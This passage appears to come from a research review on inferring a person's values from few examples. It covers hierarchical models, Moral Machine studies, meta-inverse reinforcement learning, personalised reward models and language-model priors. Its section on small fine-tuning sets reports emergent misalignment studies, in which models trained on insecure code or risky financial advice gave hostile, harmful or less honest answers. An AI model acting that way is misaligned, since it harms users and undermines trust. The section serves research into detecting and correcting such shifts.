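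The comparison with benchmark 3 supports the central claim that other people's judgements can help predict an individual's. But the full model uses both an average and a set of correlations from the group, and the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Each group was a random sample of website visitors, so the test also doesn't show whether grouping people by country or culture, as Kim and colleagues suggest, would work better.

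A further check used response times from 1,727 Americans, who took longer over dilemmas in which the model gave the two options similar scores. This suggests that the inferred weights reflect how difficult people found the choices as well as which option they picked.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

Both models add up separate weights, so they cannot represent a concern that depends on a combination of features. Collecting judgements from more people doesn't help, because the same restriction applies to everyone in the group.

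In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) compared such models with a neural network that could learn any combination, to find out what the simpler models miss. They used about 12.5 million Moral Machine judgements about an empty car that had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. A model with one weight per character predicted 73.2% of the judgements. Adding penalties for making the car swerve and for crossing illegally raised this to 76.3%, and the neural network reached 77.4%.

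Although the gap was only 1.1 percentage points, the weighted sum predicted the wrong verdict in some dilemmas. In one, the car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and a cat is crossing legally on the other side. People saved the woman in 78% of choices, while the weighted sum predicted 41% and the network 80%. The sum subtracts so much for crossing illegally and for swerving that the cat scores higher. People seem to give other considerations much less weight when they recognise that the choice is between a human and an animal. They also put more weight on age when it is the only difference between the two sides. In a choice between a man and a boy, only 11% saved the man, while the weighted sum predicted 42%.

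Agrawal and colleagues then added six features for the type of dilemma, such as humans against animals or old against young, which raised the accuracy of the weighted sum to 77.1%. People prefer to save humans over animals, but they may save the animals if all the humans are criminals. A fuller follow-up, *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), confirmed this pattern and two others in new experiments. Agrawal and colleagues found such patterns by looking for dilemmas where the network and the simple model disagreed. Testing every combination of features would have been impractical, because there are more than 11,000 even among three-way combinations of the basic features.

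For a learner with little data, a weighted sum is still a good assumption. The weighted sums already did well with as many judgements as a large laboratory experiment would collect, whereas the network needed more than about 100,000 to outperform them. A sensible compromise is to use millions of other people's judgements to learn which combinations matter, then estimate a new person's weights on those combinations from her few judgements. Agrawal and colleagues didn't estimate weights for individuals. Their models make the same prediction for everybody on each dilemma, so some of the remaining 23% of errors may be due to disagreement between people.

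### A starting point from other tasks

The researchers supplied the features in these studies. A robot that sees only camera images also has to learn which features matter, and a few demonstrations are not enough for that. A neural network that learns a reward function from so few demonstrations will tend to memorise the path the person took.

Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use demonstrations of other tasks to find a good starting point for the network. Their method, MandRIL, repeats the following steps:

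1. Take a training task and divide its demonstrations into two sets.
2. Starting from the shared parameters θ, adjust the reward function slightly so that the first set becomes more probable.
3. Measure how probable the adjusted reward function makes the second set.
4. Change θ so that step 3 gives better results across the training tasks.

In symbols, the method looks for the θ that minimises

the sum over tasks of L(held-out demonstrations; θ − α × ∇L(first demonstrations; θ))

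Here L is minus the logarithm of the probability of the demonstrations under the noisy choice formula for whole paths. The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases L fastest, so subtracting it, scaled by the step size α, lowers L. For a new task, the learner starts from θ and takes a few such steps (up to 20 helped) on the demonstrations it has.

MandRIL aims to learn a reward function that can be adapted quickly to a particular task, which is different from finding the one that does best on average. If half of the training tasks reward reaching a cup and the other half reward reaching a vase, the average reward function gives a moderate reward for each, while MandRIL's can quickly be adapted to reward either one.

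The starting point acts much like the group average in a hierarchical model. For simple models, taking a few gradient steps from θ gives the same estimate as using a bell-curve prior centred on θ. In Ana's case, a step a fifth of the way from the group's 4 points to her reading of 6 gives the same 4.4 as before. Taking more steps is equivalent to assuming that people vary more. Xu and colleagues note that the correspondence is only rough for deep networks.

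MandRIL was tested in two simulated worlds. One, SpriteWorld, is a set of maps seen from above, where the agent has to reach one object, avoid two others and keep to its preferred terrain. The learner inferred a reward function from demonstrations on one map, then had to apply it to a new map with the same objects in different places. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even with objects that were missing from its training tasks. A network that learned each task from scratch needed 20 or more to match it.

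The second world was a set of furnished houses seen in the first person. The tasks were to go somewhere, or to pick up an object and carry it somewhere else. MandRIL trained on 1,004 tasks, and the learner then received five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows how often the best plan under the learned reward function succeeded.

| Method | Moving an object, familiar houses | Going somewhere, familiar houses | Moving an object, new houses | Going somewhere, new houses |
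|---|---|---|---|---|
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |
| Learning from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| Starting from the average reward function | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| MandRIL before any demonstrations | 6.0% | 35.3% | 4.3% | 34.6% |

The learned starting point helped mainly with the harder task. Using the average reward function as the prior was worse than using no prior, so data from other tasks isn't enough if the learner combines it badly.

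Xu and colleagues also report overall success rates in familiar houses of 77.3% for MandRIL and 65.4% for learning from scratch. The 77.3% seems too high. The other methods' overall rates imply that about half of these tasks were of each type, and with that split, MandRIL's scores on the two types average about 72%. Its advantage would then be about 6 points instead of 12.

These experiments are better evidence about learning tasks than about learning values. The tasks differed mostly in which object to reach and where to take it, and no people took part in the tests. A prior learned from such tasks would help a robot predict that people often want things moved from one room to another, but not whether they would wake a cat to do it.

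### Personalised reward models

Developers of language models usually pool comparisons from many people and train one reward model for all of them. A personalised reward model is instead a weighted sum of a few shared components, with different weights for each user.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the components and the weights together from users who have already supplied comparisons. For a new user, it keeps the components fixed and fits only the weights. The idea comes from recommendation systems, which are built on the assumption that a few underlying patterns explain most of the variation in what people like. With five components and 16 possible levels for each weight, a new user's weights can be specified in only 20 bits.

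Other methods share different things between users. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) adjusts the reward model itself for each user, by multiplying a matrix shared by all users by a small matrix specific to that user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns a shared starting point that can be adapted to a user with a few comparisons, as MandRIL does with demonstrations. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) trains a network to estimate a probability distribution over a new user's weights from their comparisons, with no further fitting. Bose and colleagues also mention a few-shot method by Singh and colleagues that uses synthetic users.

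The most informative test so far used real users, and its results were discouraging. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) split each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation, to measure how much the personal part improved predictions. The data were comparisons between chatbot answers and came from PRISM, with about 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with about 15,000 from five countries.

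Eldagla and colleagues first had to correct a bug in the published code for LoRe. The code stored each preferred answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a learner could recognise the rejected answer by its punctuation. After the correction, LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model it started from. They report that private correspondence with the LoRe team indicates that the bug affected LoRe's published results. Anyone who reused the code would need to check their results too.

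Eldagla and colleagues ran their main test on 200 users from Community Alignment, half of whom had supplied at least 225 comparisons. The general-purpose reward model predicted 64% of the held-out comparisons correctly, the corrected LoRe 61% and their own method 67%. But removing every user's personal deviation changed their method's accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so almost all of the improvement came from the part of the model shared across users.

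They then learned the shared part from 140 of the users and fitted personal deviations for the other 60, using 5, 10, 25 or 50 comparisons each. This never beat treating the new user as average. With 5 comparisons it was 1.2 percentage points worse, because the learner was fitting noise.

A method that can't detect personal preferences would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested it on preferences they had planted.

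| Data | Where the preferences came from | Accuracy with one reward function for everyone | Accuracy with each user's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Real users | 67% | 67% |
| Artificial personas judging the same answers | Planted | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM answers, with two groups given opposite tastes | Planted | 57% | 88% |

The method can therefore find strong personal preferences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues stress that it could still miss preferences that are weaker or that the language model's features don't capture. They used only one underlying reward model. Even with the artificial personas, the method matched only about half of the users to their own preferences.

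The formula for Ana's estimate suggests one explanation, which is that people differ little in what they want from a chatbot compared with the noise in their answers. In that case, s is close to 0 and the group average is the best available guess. The noise may well be large. Someone who picks the better answer 67% of the time gives at most 0.085 bits of information per comparison, so 50 comparisons carry at most about 4 bits, enough for one weight with 16 levels. If this is right, the experiment supports learning from other people, since the shared part also improved predictions for new users by 2.9 points, but it casts doubt on the claim that a handful of ordinary comparisons can then show how a particular user differs.

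### What a value means and how much it matters

The components of a personalised reward model have no fixed meaning. If the weights can take any sign, mixing the components into new ones and adjusting everyone's weights to compensate leaves the predictions unchanged. We therefore can't conclude that a given component measures a particular value, such as honesty. This makes it difficult to let users see or correct the values the model has inferred for them.

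Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this by starting with named values and separately learning what each value means in a particular setting (its *grounding*) and how much weight each person gives it. In their example, a driver chooses between a short route through a congested city centre and a longer one on the motorway. They ground efficiency in travel time and sustainability in fuel use.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total, if efficiency has twice the weight |
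|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

This driver takes the motorway even though she cares more about efficiency, because the motorway saves a lot of fuel and takes only slightly longer. She would choose the city centre only if efficiency had more than 2.67 times the weight of sustainability. Once the learner has the groundings, it can infer from her choice whether her ratio is above or below 2.67. The meaning of "twice the weight" also depends on the units, so the same weights would represent a different trade-off if the learner measured time in minutes instead of hours.

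The learner can take the groundings from experts, who compare options on one value at a time, and use them for everyone, so it has to learn only one ratio for each new driver. This relies on people agreeing about what the values mean. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think they often do, as with autonomy in medicine, but note that fairness can mean either balanced give and take or an equal workload. When people disagree, the learner treats a difference in meaning as a difference in weight. For example, a driver whose electric car does well in slow traffic might choose the city centre to help the climate, and the learner would infer that she cares little about sustainability.

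*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends this to whole societies. Each agent reports which of two courses of action better serves a given value, and which it prefers overall. The learner then assigns each agent to the cluster whose weights best predict its answers, re-estimates the groundings and the clusters' weights, and repeats. It also collects answers about the behaviour that its current estimates would produce, since a reward function that fits the first answers may fail on new behaviour.

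The agents in the tests were all simulated. The first society had 15 firefighters with five different value systems, who balanced following professional practice against saving lives at all costs. The second had 28 agents with 14 value systems, who weighed reaching a destination against safety and comfort while driving. Each agent initially supplied 100 comparisons of its overall preferences, and more for each value. The clusters' weights predicted 96.8% of the firefighters' preferences and 90.8% of the drivers', compared with 92.2% and 89.0% for an existing algorithm. An earlier version without follow-up questions predicted 91.5% and 77.1%.

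These results are good, but they required far more than a handful of examples per agent. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs more data about a new agent than methods that describe each user with a few learned numbers. The advantage of their method is that people can understand what it learned, for example that one cluster of drivers values safety much more than comfort.

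### People who are unlike the others

All of these methods assume that a new person resembles the earlier ones. Xu and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption about tasks, that those in training and testing come from the same distribution. The effect on someone who differs from the earlier people depends on the method.

In a hierarchical model, evidence about the person eventually outweighs evidence about the group. Suppose a lodger who doesn't mind waking the cat moves in with Ana and her housemates. His true penalty is 0, while the group's average is 4 with a standard deviation of 1. If his readings average 0, the learner's estimate is 3.2 points after one reading, 2.0 after four and 0.8 after sixteen. Without the group, the learner would have estimated 0 from the start, but with less certainty.

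Using the group average still improves the estimate for nearly everyone else. After a single reading, it reduces the expected squared error for anyone within about 2.4 points of the average, which is almost 99% of people if the penalties follow the bell curve. The learner's prior also implies that only about one person in 16,000 would be as far from the average as the lodger. If people like him are more common than that, the learner has underestimated how much people vary. It can correct this by observing more people, but only if they include some like him.

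This matters in practice because data about other people is rarely a fair sample. The learner in the 2017 simulation observed mostly its own group, and its inferences about the other remained uncertain. Eldagla and colleagues kept only English-language comparisons from Community Alignment users who had supplied at least 50. The shared preferences they had learned from PRISM predicted Community Alignment choices worse than the general-purpose reward model did. So preferences shared by one set of users may not carry over to another, though the two datasets also differ in their questions.

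Methods with fixed components can fail completely. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so it describes every user as a blend of the components. With a single component, it can't represent someone who dislikes what others like, and it correctly predicted 51% of the artificial personas' choices, about the same as guessing. The method that allows negative weights predicted 89%. Giving LoRe a second component that pointed the other way solved this problem. But if a new user cares about something that no combination of the components can express, more comparisons won't help, because the learner can't change the components for that user.

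Clusters have a milder version of the same problem. The learner described the simulated drivers' 14 value systems with only four to six clusters, partly because the method is designed to find a short description of the society. As a result, many drivers got someone else's weights. The method puts a driver with unusual values in the nearest cluster, however far away it is.

Such failures are hard to see because results are usually reported as averages over users, as are most of the figures above. A learner can do well on average while being badly wrong about a few people. In a house of 70 people, a learner that keeps taking the long way round for a lodger who doesn't mind the cat would still be right about the other 69. A more useful test would also measure accuracy for the people furthest from the group average, and how many examples the learner needed before it stopped treating them like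 everyone else.

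## Do language models already hold usable knowledge of human values?

We can learn about Ana from her housemates only if somebody has recorded what they did. A language model starts from a far larger record. Its developers train it to predict the next word in text where people constantly want things, praise one another, complain and have regrets.

To predict that text well, the model has to represent some of what people care about. Suppose Ana is tiptoeing round a sleeping cat in a story when a housemate slams the door. She is more likely to wince than cheer in the next sentence, and a model that has learned this will predict that sentence better. The same knowledge should make the model more likely to finish "Ana took the long way because…" with the cat than with the picture. A value learner could use those probabilities as its prior.

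People often run together three claims about such models:

- A model can predict human value judgements.
- A learner can use the model's knowledge to infer a particular person's values from few examples.
- The model acts on those values itself.

Any of these could be true without the others. A novelist can predict what a cruel character will do without being cruel, and a pollster can predict an election correctly without knowing how her neighbour votes.

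### Predicting people's judgements

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers first treated machine morality as a prediction problem. The ETHICS benchmark of 2020 tested whether models could reproduce people's moral judgements, with some promising results. A later system called Delphi learned from 1.75 million judgements, most of them by educated people in the United States. Larger language models come close to the average preferences of visitors to the Moral Machine, but where people only lean towards one option, the models choose it almost every time.

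Exaggeration matters if the model's answers become a prior. Suppose 80% of people in Ana's position would mind waking the cat and 20% care only about time. A learner with that prior has to see someone take the 4-step route past the cat once before it favours the explanation that they care only about time. If the model had exaggerated the 80% to 99%, the learner would have to see three such choices.

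*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers used a simple linear formula to identify moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, from a model's internal activity. This suggests that models can form these categories from text without explicit moral training. The paper also warns that text collections dominated by English can skew models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

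In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo (2025) collected 1,618 real moral dilemmas, each with a range of human verdicts and the reasons people gave. Language models matched the spread of human verdicts only when most people agreed, and the match worsened sharply as disagreement grew. Russo also sorted 3,783 expressions of value from the written reasons into 60 values, and the models relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Conditioning the models on value profiles taken from people improved the match by 64%. So the models can express more variety than they do by default, but someone must first supply the human profiles.

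Models differ from groups of people in similar ways. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) compared many models with a nationally representative human sample. The models relied on different moral foundations from the sample and from one another, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used dilemmas that native speakers of several languages had judged. In English, Russian and Chinese, wording about care and fairness made the models more likely to judge an act permissible, while wording about loyalty, authority and sanctity made them less likely to. The models' decisions were only inconsistently related to the values that native speakers of each language reported.

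These studies mostly compare people's judgements with the models' own, so they don't directly test whether models know what people value. A model may be able to predict that a retired farmer would judge a dilemma differently than it does. To test that, researchers have to ask the model about particular people.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, did this with seven sets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. They gave a language model a description of the kind of choice and, in one version, of the person, such as a woman aged 39–54 who commutes second class and pays her own fare. The model then output the person's likely trade-offs, such as how many francs she would pay to save an hour. The researchers converted these answers into the weights of a weighted sum and predicted the person's choices with the noisy choice formula. They compared this prior with an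 uninformed prior centred on zero and a hierarchical Bayesian model fitted to hundreds of other people's choices. The table shows how often each prior predicted correctly before the learner was given any of the person's choices.

| Choices | Uninformed prior | Language model, told only about the task | Language model, also told about the person | Hierarchical model, also told about the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
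| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| Trips in London | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| New cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| New cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric or petrol car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

The language model improved on the uninformed prior on every dataset. The two largest gains, on the Swiss and London trips, look bigger than they are because the uninformed prior did worse there than random guessing, which would have scored 35% and 25%. Describing the person raised the language model's accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on four, so most of what the model contributed was knowledge of what people in general want from a train or a credit card. Data from other people who had faced the same choices did better than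 the language model on every dataset.

### Which actions are alike?

A model that can't predict Ana's values may still help a learner generalise from what she has shown. In the simplest case, the learner has one example and predicts

value of a new action = similarity to the known action × value of the known action

where 0 is neutral. Suppose the learner knows that waking the cat is worth −4 to Ana. If waking a baby has a similarity of 0.8 to waking a cat, the learner predicts −3.2 for it without ever seeing her near a baby. A learner that measured similarity by spelling would treat "waking the cat" and "walking the cat" as almost the same act, and would expect her to hate both.

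In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested whether learners do better when they represent similarity between actions much as people do. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or starting a café after saving up for it. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were. Another 200 each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten values, with 20 people per value.

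The researchers then collected similarity ratings for the same actions from 20 language models. They measured each model's representational alignment, the rank correlation between its ratings and people's. Alignment ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 scored highest.

A simple learner used each model's similarities to look for highly rated actions. In each round of this task, known as a multi-armed bandit, the learner picked one of ten available actions and received its human rating plus a little noise. After 1,000 rounds with 25 of the actions, it chose among the other 25 with no further feedback. The table shows how strongly representational alignment correlated with the average rating of the actions the learner chose.

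| Value | While learning | On new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Social status | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

Human-like similarities helped most with new actions. The paper's theory predicts this, because an error about how a new action relates to the known ones does more damage than an error about how the known ones relate to each other. The exception was difficulty, for which Wynn and colleagues found no significant benefit. They suspect that how hard an action is depends too much on who is doing it.

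The evidence about safety is more mixed. Wynn and colleagues counted an action as bad if its rating was below 50. With new actions, learners with more human-like similarities chose fewer bad ones for every value except difficulty. While learning, however, they chose slightly more bad actions for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty. The researchers explain that these were mostly actions just below the cut-off, and that the same learners chose far fewer of the very bad ones.

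How well a learner avoids immoral actions can depend heavily on how it measures similarity between actions. In a control experiment, a learner given people's similarity ratings chose an immoral action in about 38 of the 1,000 learning rounds and 18 of the 1,000 rounds with new actions. When similarity depended only on the length of the description, it chose one in 594 and 438 rounds. The results with people's ratings are closer to an upper limit on performance than to what language models offer, because no model's similarities correlated with people's above 0.40. In an earlier simulation, learners whose similarities were poor enough did worse than one that ignored similarity.

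The experiment is also limited evidence about learning from few examples, because with 1,000 rounds and 25 actions, the learner could try each action 40 times on average. The ratings were averages over 20 Americans, so the learner was inferring a group's values. Wynn and colleagues also had nine chat models play the game directly. The models chose almost no immoral actions, which left little room for representational alignment to make a difference (its correlation with the average rating was 0.1).

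### Letting the model ask the questions

A language model can also interview the person. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) reported that free-form questions from a model sometimes revealed people's preferences more accurately, and with less effort from them, than earlier methods. The model had no explicit record of its remaining uncertainty, so it couldn't calculate which question would be most informative.

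*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between GPT-4 and a Bayesian learner in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 names ten features that might matter for a task, such as whether a news article is about science, and ranks them by importance. Under the prior, people differ more on the higher-ranked features. The learner then finds the comparison with the largest expected information gain, GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question, and the learner uses the answer to update its weights.

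About 40 people tried each version of the system, answering questions for five minutes and then choosing between news articles in 15 pairs. The learner learned more from OPEN's comparisons than from comparisons GPT-4 had chosen itself. More surprisingly, given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian learner predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was useful for naming the features but worse than the Bayesian learner at drawing conclusions from the answers.

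Later systems have kept this division. *BED-LLM* (2025) chooses questions by information gain, while a language model supplies the possible answers and their probabilities. In a test with 200 simulated film-watchers, its recommendations were better liked than those of a model that chose its own questions. The film-watchers were language models playing a role, so their preferences may have been unusually easy for another language model to infer.

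Arcanjo and colleagues' results on real people's choices show how many examples the language model saves. For the London trips, electric cars and beer, the uninformed prior caught up with the language model's prior in accuracy after the learner had seen one choice by each person, so the language model saved about one example. On Swiss travel, American cars and credit cards, the language model's prior kept a lead of 2 to 4 percentage points for longer. Accuracy depends only on which option the learner ranked as most likely, and the language model's prior often gave better probabilities even after the two priors were equally accurate.

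They also calculated how many other people a developer would have to survey to do as well as the language model's prior. Judged by its probabilities, the prior matched a survey of about 6 to 40 people. Judged by accuracy, it matched a survey of at most about 6 people on every dataset except beer, where it matched about 65. Once the researchers had surveyed 25 people, the survey's averages were at least as good as the model's on all seven datasets.

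Using the language model as a prior worked better than leaving the whole inference to it, as in Handa and colleagues' experiment. Arcanjo and colleagues also gave the model a person's past choices and asked it to predict the next one directly. Direct prediction was never significantly better than updating the prior by Bayes' rule, and was up to 18 points less accurate. Their main model had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most of the seven other small models they tried did about as well before being given any choices, so size made little difference within that range.

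The language model was also badly overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range for each trade-off, but had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before the learner could learn at a normal speed. They eventually ignored the stated ranges and used one fixed width for every trade-off.

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, found the same weakness outside the study of values. They asked two recent models how strongly various features affect outcomes such as house prices, and used the answers as priors for small samples. Across 18 further problems, the models' estimates helped on six and hurt on four. Averaging 20 answers from a model was no more accurate than using a single answer, because the model's errors barely changed from one answer to the next. A learner that treated the 20 answers as independent opinions would therefore become far too confident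 in an estimate that contained those errors.

Much of that error arose because the models' answers tended to reflect what goes with a feature overall rather than its effect when everything else stays the same. The same problem would affect judgments about values. If people mostly hang pictures along quiet routes, a model's estimate of how much people like walking past pictures might include the appeal of the quiet. A prior from a language model could therefore contain the same confusion that Ana's walk does not resolve.

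### How much does a model's general knowledge replace?

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model's general knowledge with data on how preferences go together. Each task had 15 possible preferences, such as wanting humour, formal definitions or worked examples in an answer, and each simulated user cared about only two to four of them.

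Their method, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles of other users which preferences tend to occur together. It then uses a new user's answers to five questions to infer their other preferences. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for example, CAPE raises its estimate of how likely they are to want formal definitions. The researchers scored each method on a scale where 0% is a generic answer and 100% is an answer written with full knowledge of the user.

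| Method | Questions asked | Score across four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with 8 billion parameters, prompted to ask informative questions | 5 | 18–31% |
| The same model, trained by trial and error to ask useful questions | 5 | 55–76% |
| Average preferences of other users | 0 | 72–82% |
| CAPE | 5 | 77–87% |

A method that asked no questions and assigned everyone the average preferences did far better than a language model that asked five questions. CAPE scored only about 4 to 6 points higher than the average method, and it lost most of this advantage when the researchers removed the correlations between preferences. The pattern was even more pronounced in real users' comparisons of chatbot answers, where the shared part of a personalised reward model accounted for nearly all of its performance.

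The comparison isn't entirely fair to language models, because the prompted model was small and several generations old, and it had no data on the other users, who were simulated. But Bose and colleagues cite a larger evaluation in which leading models also struggled. In 29% of cases, a model that tried to find out what a user wanted gave an answer that suited the user less well than a generic one.

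A learner can use a language model to infer someone's values, but in experiments so far this has replaced only an example or two from the person, or a small survey of other people. The benefit may be larger where no survey is possible. All seven of Arcanjo and colleagues' datasets came with a short, pre-chosen list of features. For an open-ended task, finding such a list could require most of the information needed to infer someone's values, and a language model can write one in seconds. None of these experiments measured how many fewer examples a learner would need with a list written by a model.

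### Small training sets that change a model's conduct

A model that can predict what people value will not necessarily act on those values. A model trained only to predict text can continue a threatening letter as fluently as a kind one. Developers change its behavior by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a much smaller set of examples.

Early experiments suggested that getting a model to answer requests helpfully could take very little data. In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on only 1,000 carefully chosen requests and replies. Human judges considered its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Later that year, Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues got similar behavior from models without fine-tuning, by putting three examples and some instructions in the prompt. A thousand examples can't contain much information about human values, so the models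 must already have had most of what they needed. However, the examples mainly taught the format of a polite, thorough answer, and the judges were rating helpfulness. Developers now use far more data.

Clearer evidence comes from emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) stresses the importance of their control experiment, in which most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when the examples presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. The misbehaviour therefore depended on what the code implied about its writer, not on the flawed code alone.

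One way to understand this is to treat the model as a mixture of the kinds of writer it learned to predict. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.98 for a well-meaning helper and 0.02 for a malicious one, and that the well-meaning helper would slip a hidden flaw into someone's code 10% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. After three examples of code with hidden flaws, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the malicious helper from 0.02 to 0.91. If the user has asked for flawed code to teach with, both helpers would supply it, and the probability stays at 0.02. The numbers are made up, and fine-tuning doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, but this would explain why training on one narrow task affects behavior on others, since a writer who is malicious when writing code is probably also malicious when giving medical advice.

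Several findings fit this explanation. The persona paper found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that four unrelated kinds of bad training data had in common. These directions existed before the fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never seen the bad data made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Spreading the same number of bad examples over more subjects made the problem worse, as we would expect if varied misdeeds are better evidence of a bad character.

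Other evidence shows that the misbehaviour is uneven across questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get bad answers. The effects of the bad data seem to have spread through connections that the model had already formed in earlier training.

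The experiments imply that these models don't store each value separately, which is encouraging for a value learner. Honesty about code, care in medical advice and goodwill towards humanity are connected, so evidence about one can shift the rest, as a structural prior is supposed to allow. But the connections are between traits of characters in text, where villains tend to be bad in every respect. Real people are less consistent, and someone who cheats on his taxes may be devoted to his cat. The experiments also move a model towards a stock character that it already represents well. They don't show that a few thousand examples, let alone a few, would move it to Ana's mixture of concerns.

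Researchers also disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as open. It cites evidence that measured misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. It also cites evidence that the usual measure doesn't separate bad intentions from a general loss of ability, which would also produce some harmful answers.

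*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a 70-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its score on a test of honesty fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then added the direction that had represented honesty in the original model to the misaligned model's internal activity. The honesty score rose to 79.4%, higher than before the fine-tuning. The model evidently still represented honesty and had only stopped acting on it. However, 24.2% of its answers remained misaligned, so restoring honesty did not restore all its other values.

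### Leanings that come with the model

A reward model built from a language model inherits the language model's leanings. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever.

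The models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma did so for words about communion, such as "love" and "friends". The difference was medium-sized across 54 versions of the question. The original language models showed the same split before anyone had trained them on human preferences. The split also tended to be larger in bigger models.

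Different developers might have used different data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, starting from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. In a second set of experiments, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000 and found that it took roughly 100,000 to bring the models close together.

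Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000. That team used a training method designed to preserve much of the original language model, which may explain why the gap lasted.

The apparent conflict with emergent misalignment, where a few thousand examples changed a model's conduct across many subjects, probably comes from a difference in how much the examples have in common. Every sample of insecure code pushed the model in the same direction. Ordinary comparisons between chatbot answers hardly ever involve a choice between love and freedom, so 100,000 of them may contain too little information about that choice to override the base model's leaning.

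If so, a developer who picks a base model also picks a prior, usually without knowing what it contains. If a leaning takes 100,000 comparisons to correct, Ana could not make enough in her lifetime to offset it. Answering a few questions about the trade-off itself would work better, but someone has to suspect the leaning before they can ask. Christian and colleagues looked closely at only two dimensions of value, mostly through one-word answers, so nobody knows how many other leanings there are.

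### Do people write what they value?

A more basic objection is that language models learn from text, and people don't always write what they value. They write to impress, to be polite or to win an argument. They also write about what is unusual, so a fight over someone waking a cat is more likely to end up online than the many times people walked around one. People who write little, or write in languages with little text online, are barely represented.

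The usual reply is that behaviour leaves the same gap, since a learner needs an assumption about the planner whether it watches someone or reads what she writes. Text also contains many descriptions of what people do, in diaries, reviews, court reports and complaints about neighbours.

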